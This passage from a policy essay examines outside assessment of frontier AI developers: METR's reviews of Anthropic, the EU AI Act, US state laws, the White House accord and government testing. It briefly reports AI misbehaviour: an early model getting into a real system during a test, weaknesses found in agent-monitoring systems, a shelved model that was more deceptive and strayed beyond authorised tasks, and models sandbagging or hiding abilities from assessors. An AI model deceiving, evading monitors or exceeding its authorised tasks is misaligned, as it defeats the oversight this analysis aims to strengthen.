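In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real system in January 2026. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew this in March, when METR drew some of its confidence in the model from weeks of public use without major incidents. METR's statement was still correct, because the incident happened in a test and not in public use. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them. METR had made nearly the same point in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting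 incidents if it wanted to argue from their absence.

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed another surprise of this kind. Its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), links the gap to a higher retrospective estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

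### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and objects to METR's size, funding, lack of power and ties to the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It supported the organisation from which METR split off, and it funded a RAND programme that recently gave METR ten million dollars. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the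 company's president. He and three others wrote the pilot risk report, the first that METR reviewed.

METR responds to this sort of criticism with a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses those that remain. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does accept free use of their models, which Gyges objects is worth millions of dollars. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need Anthropic's money, but it would find it much harder to do without Anthropic's models and data. Anthropic's own criteria require an evaluator to be financially and operationally independent of the company, and METR's operational independence is doubtful.

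The reviews don't settle how independent METR is. It has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, contradicted the main message of the company's public wording on research speed, and published all of this, which a thoroughly captured reviewer wouldn't do. But it has also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times. One would expect that either if the risk really was low or if METR felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion.

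Gyges suggests that METR should hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the result, which would be cheap and sensible. A more direct test would be a back-check, in which Anthropic could give a second organisation the same private evidence and have it write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. Back-checks seem to have helped keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, but nobody has done this with Anthropic's evidence yet. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company in early talks with Anthropic about evaluations, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

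METR's size is the easiest objection to quantify. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people in Anthropic's offices would have needed almost 13 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million flagged transcripts at a minute each. Only an AI model can get through so much text, and Anthropic used its own. An outside team would need a huge amount of computing to repeat the search, probably from the company it was checking. So the staffing problem and the dependence on free model use are the same problem, and more donations would solve only part of it.

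Gyges is right that the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank supervisors work for the state and can have people prosecuted, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end METR's access. But a public arrangement is harder to end than a private one. METR's team inside the company is now public knowledge, so if it left, people would ask why, and Anthropic would have to answer or let them assume the worst. In the four-company pilot, a participant could have left quietly. Publicity offers less protection against occasional refusals. If Anthropic turned down one request in ten, and always the most revealing one, readers would find out only if METR told them.

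### Who acts on the findings

Anthropic has usually responded to METR by correcting documents. It fixed issues in the 2025 report before publication, planned revisions to both reports METR reviewed in early 2026, and re-examined its training when METR questioned an answer. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

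None of the five reviews could have stopped a release. They covered models that Anthropic was already using or selling, and METR had no authority over those models. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but the developer still decides what to do about the results.

The clearest case of an assessment stopping a model's release came from a developer's own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

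This is good evidence that self-assessment can constrain a company, since a company that cancels a product loses money and helps its competitors. The testers had the model before release and worked for the company that could stop it, and an outside reviewer rarely has either advantage. But outsiders heard about this model because it failed. To judge the models that OpenAI passed, they would need to know how close each one came to failing the same standard, and whether the standard changed.

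## What AI laws and agreements require of developers and assessors

The law did not require Anthropic to let METR into its offices, and Anthropic could legally ask METR to leave. Lawmakers have started to require AI assessments, but they mostly leave the assessing to developers. The European Union has the most detailed rules. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

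### Which systems need an outside assessor in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires conformity assessments for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The others are used in one of eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

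Article 43 decides who assesses each kind:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications the European Commission issues in their place | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider applied only some of them | A notified body |
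| Systems in the other seven areas | The provider alone |
| AI in an already regulated product | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

Providers generally choose their own notified body. If a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body instead.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore assess it alone. New York City requires an independent bias audit of the same sort of software, although the EU's requirements cover much more than bias. Under the EU's rules, a provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, despite its purpose, because it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk. The provider must write down its reasons, and systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. Outsiders still have some of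 the same doubt as in New York, where employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### What the two procedures check

The EU AI Act's *Annex VI* sets out internal control, the procedure for providers who assess themselves. It has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and security.
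3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

In the second step, the provider judges a file that it wrote itself. The third step is more useful because the provider compares the file with what it did. This should reveal a dataset change that an engineer forgot to record, but it won't expose a provider that knows its file is false.

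Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation. It gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only after trying every other reasonable means and finding them insufficient. After certification, it carries out periodic audits.

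That last condition would be a serious weakness if the model might be sandbagging. Further training, the best method in the auditing game, requires the weights, and an assessor who sees nothing wrong would struggle to argue that the other methods had failed. But a face-matching system is much more likely to work badly for some groups of people than to hide an ability, and examining the data is a good way to find that kind of fault.

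Anyone who gives a notified body or an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Why lawmakers held back

In the Act's preamble, legislators explained that they were limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers' experience was in product safety and AI posed different risks. For example, a laboratory that can test whether a kettle is electrically safe may not be able to tell whether a credit score is unfair. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

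This was a reasonable description of 2021, but the policy tends to preserve the shortage of assessors, because few firms will train them for work that no law requires. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence of how well internal control has worked will come largely from faults found after a system is in use, and some faults, such as an unfair credit score, are hard for the person harmed to notice.

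None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The law firm Cooley identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

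Late standards were a large part of the reason. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The delay also causes a problem under Article 43, because a provider of a biometric system can't assess itself until standards exist. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, all these providers will need a notified body at the same time, and the notified bodies will be new to the work.

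### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 43 doesn't apply to models such as GPT or Claude themselves. The Act treats them as general-purpose models and gives the developers of the most powerful ones separate duties, including testing them and reducing "systemic" risks. These developers don't need a certificate from a notified body, and can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

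The code commits its signatories to testing a model themselves and having qualified independent evaluators test it too. A developer can skip the external testing only if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable, or if it started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

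The exception for similar models worries me more for a new model than for a minor update, because the developer makes the comparison and relies partly on test scores.

A model that hides an ability could be exempted from outside testing because it looks similar to its predecessor. The exemption for developers who cannot find an outside evaluator gives them little reason to search hard, but without it a shortage of evaluators would effectively ban new models.

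After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, if any, and a version with few safeguards. Evaluators still can't rule out a hidden ability with this access alone.

If a developer's documents leave the European Commission unsure, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. American regulators have no comparable right to demand access to a frontier model.

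### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on large frontier developers, companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
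|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who picks the auditor | No auditor | No auditor | The developer |
| Access owed to an auditor | None | None | Material reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

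All three states let the developer write its own framework and hold it largely to the promises it makes there. The developer also chooses how much the framework covers. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for weapons knowledge with three named methods. The argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows what a good fixed standard would contain, and a bad one could commit developers to outdated tests. Publishing the frameworks also lets critics compare companies' promises.

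California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements. The state fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue, a tenth of it from one product, and would have to delay that product by a month if it told the truth. The delay would cost about $4 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter the lie even if the state were certain to discover it. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. Investor lawsuits and the loss of customers may well deter American developers more than the state fines do.

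### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls. Latham & Watkins similarly writes that the auditor judges whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act. But DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on frameworks.

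The difference matters for incident reports. Under the wider reading, an auditor could look for incidents that a developer never reported, a gap that NHTSA had great trouble closing with Tesla. Under the narrower reading, the auditor could ignore unreported incidents. Under either reading, a developer could pass with a weak framework as long as it followed that framework exactly.

The Illinois law does more to protect auditors' independence than New York City's hiring law. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. Skadden adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send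 the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

Even so, Illinois still lets developers hire their own auditors, an arrangement that Gujarat abandoned. The fee for this year's audit can't depend on the result, but the developer decides whom to hire next year. The developer could also ask several firms how they would interpret "substantially complied" before choosing one. The rules described by the law firms don't include random assignment or back-checks, although some of the best evidence from Gujarat was for back-checks.

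Insiders may prove a better source of information than the auditor. At Volkswagen and Daihatsu, employees knew about the cheating long before any assessor did. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that staff can also use a hotline run by the attorney general, whereas New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

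### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use;
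- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Large companies use a similar arrangement for financial reporting, with controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial auditors also work to detailed standards, American regulators inspect the auditors of listed companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such standards, inspections or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal duties, though Donald Trump called it morally binding.

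The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check against. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but would then be judging rules it had helped to write. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit.

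Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but her objection is correct, as shown by TÜV's ties to PIP.

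### Government testers without a veto

The US government also tests models before release, through a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May, according to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers would give the centre early access to their models.

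An executive order that followed on 2 June set up a framework for the government to spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, Newsday reported. Developers can decline to take part. The order gives officials no authority to block a launch, even if they find something alarming, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

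A government tester doesn't depend on developers for fees, and it can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that a private auditor would never see. But it needs money and some independence from politics. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

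Former officials also told reporters that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier account of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders couldn't easily tell because they no longer see the findings.

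The public may not know the rules of the government's review. In September a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release the framework behind the June order. Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, but those reasons don't apply to the list of what they test for. Readers learn very little from a developer's statement that the government tested its model unless they know what the government looked for and what it found.

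Congress could give such testing a firmer legal basis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that remains a proposal, has a section on the centre and a separate part on independent verification.

### Four levels of assurance

These schemes use words such as "independent" and "audit" for very different amounts of scrutiny. The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues offer a way to compare them:

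- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company as a whole.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
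- At level 4, the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions.

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. The material an auditor might need includes the model's internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

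The laws and agreements don't use this scale, so placing them on it takes some judgement:

| Scheme | What an outsider can see | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | Nothing before sale | None |
| EU notified body | Data and documents, and the model as a last resort | 1 to 2, but for one system |
| EU code of practice | The model, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards | 1 |
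| California and New York | Published documents and reports to the state | None |
| Illinois audit | Material reasonably necessary for the audit | 1, or 2 with a wide scope |
| White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Undefined |
| US government testing | Models that developers choose to share | About 1 for officials, none for the public |

Level 2 is the goal for the leading companies, but none of these schemes guarantees it. METR's voluntary access at Anthropic comes closer than any access the law requires. Illinois could reach Level 2 under its current law if auditors interpret "reasonably necessary" broadly and developers don't contest that interpretation.

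### Cost and capacity

Desai warns that an outside audit process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. This is a good argument against requiring the same audit of everyone, but a weak one against the Illinois law, because even a $5 million audit would take only 1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The greater burden is probably the time the developer's own experts spend explaining their work to the auditor while competitors' experts continue theirs. Requiring audits of all the leading companies reduces that disadvantage.

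The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

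Few organisations could assemble such a team alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and Desai wants technical evaluators to work with people experienced in checking controls and evidence. Software can do some of the routine monitoring. A requirement that starts in 2028 also gives firms a reason to train people now, whereas the accord gave companies four weeks' notice of the deadline for hiring someone.

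Having more auditors won't help if they are bad. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also do back-checks, which no scheme in the table requires.

### Trade secrets and false reassurance

Developers have secrets worth protecting, which is a reason to control how auditors get access but not a good reason to refuse it. They already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, or having an AI model summarise material that the team can't see directly. The summary would need checking, especially if the model belongs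 to the developer.

The case for withholding details from the public is stronger, but people disagree about who should decide what to withhold. Anthropic's chief executive said that the company couldn't redact evaluators' findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". California has a sensible partial answer for the documents that developers publish themselves. A developer may remove trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so that investigators can later check whether it was honest about its reasons.

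Working closely with the company's staff can also make it hard for auditors to criticise them. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become their friends. A fixed term for each auditor would reduce this danger.

An audit can leave people worse informed if they assume the auditor saw more than it did. In the earlier example with 80% of defects hidden, a reader who thought nothing was hidden would underestimate the risk after a pass by a factor of about six. An old audit can also mislead readers. Illinois requires one audit a year, and a developer may release several models in that time, so a reader could mistake a report on last year's practices for a verdict on this month's model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

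Readers can put too much faith in a developer's own report as well as in an audit, so abolishing audits wouldn't remove the problem. Auditors could reduce it with little effort by stating at the top of each report which level of assurance they reached, which material they asked for and which requests the developer refused.
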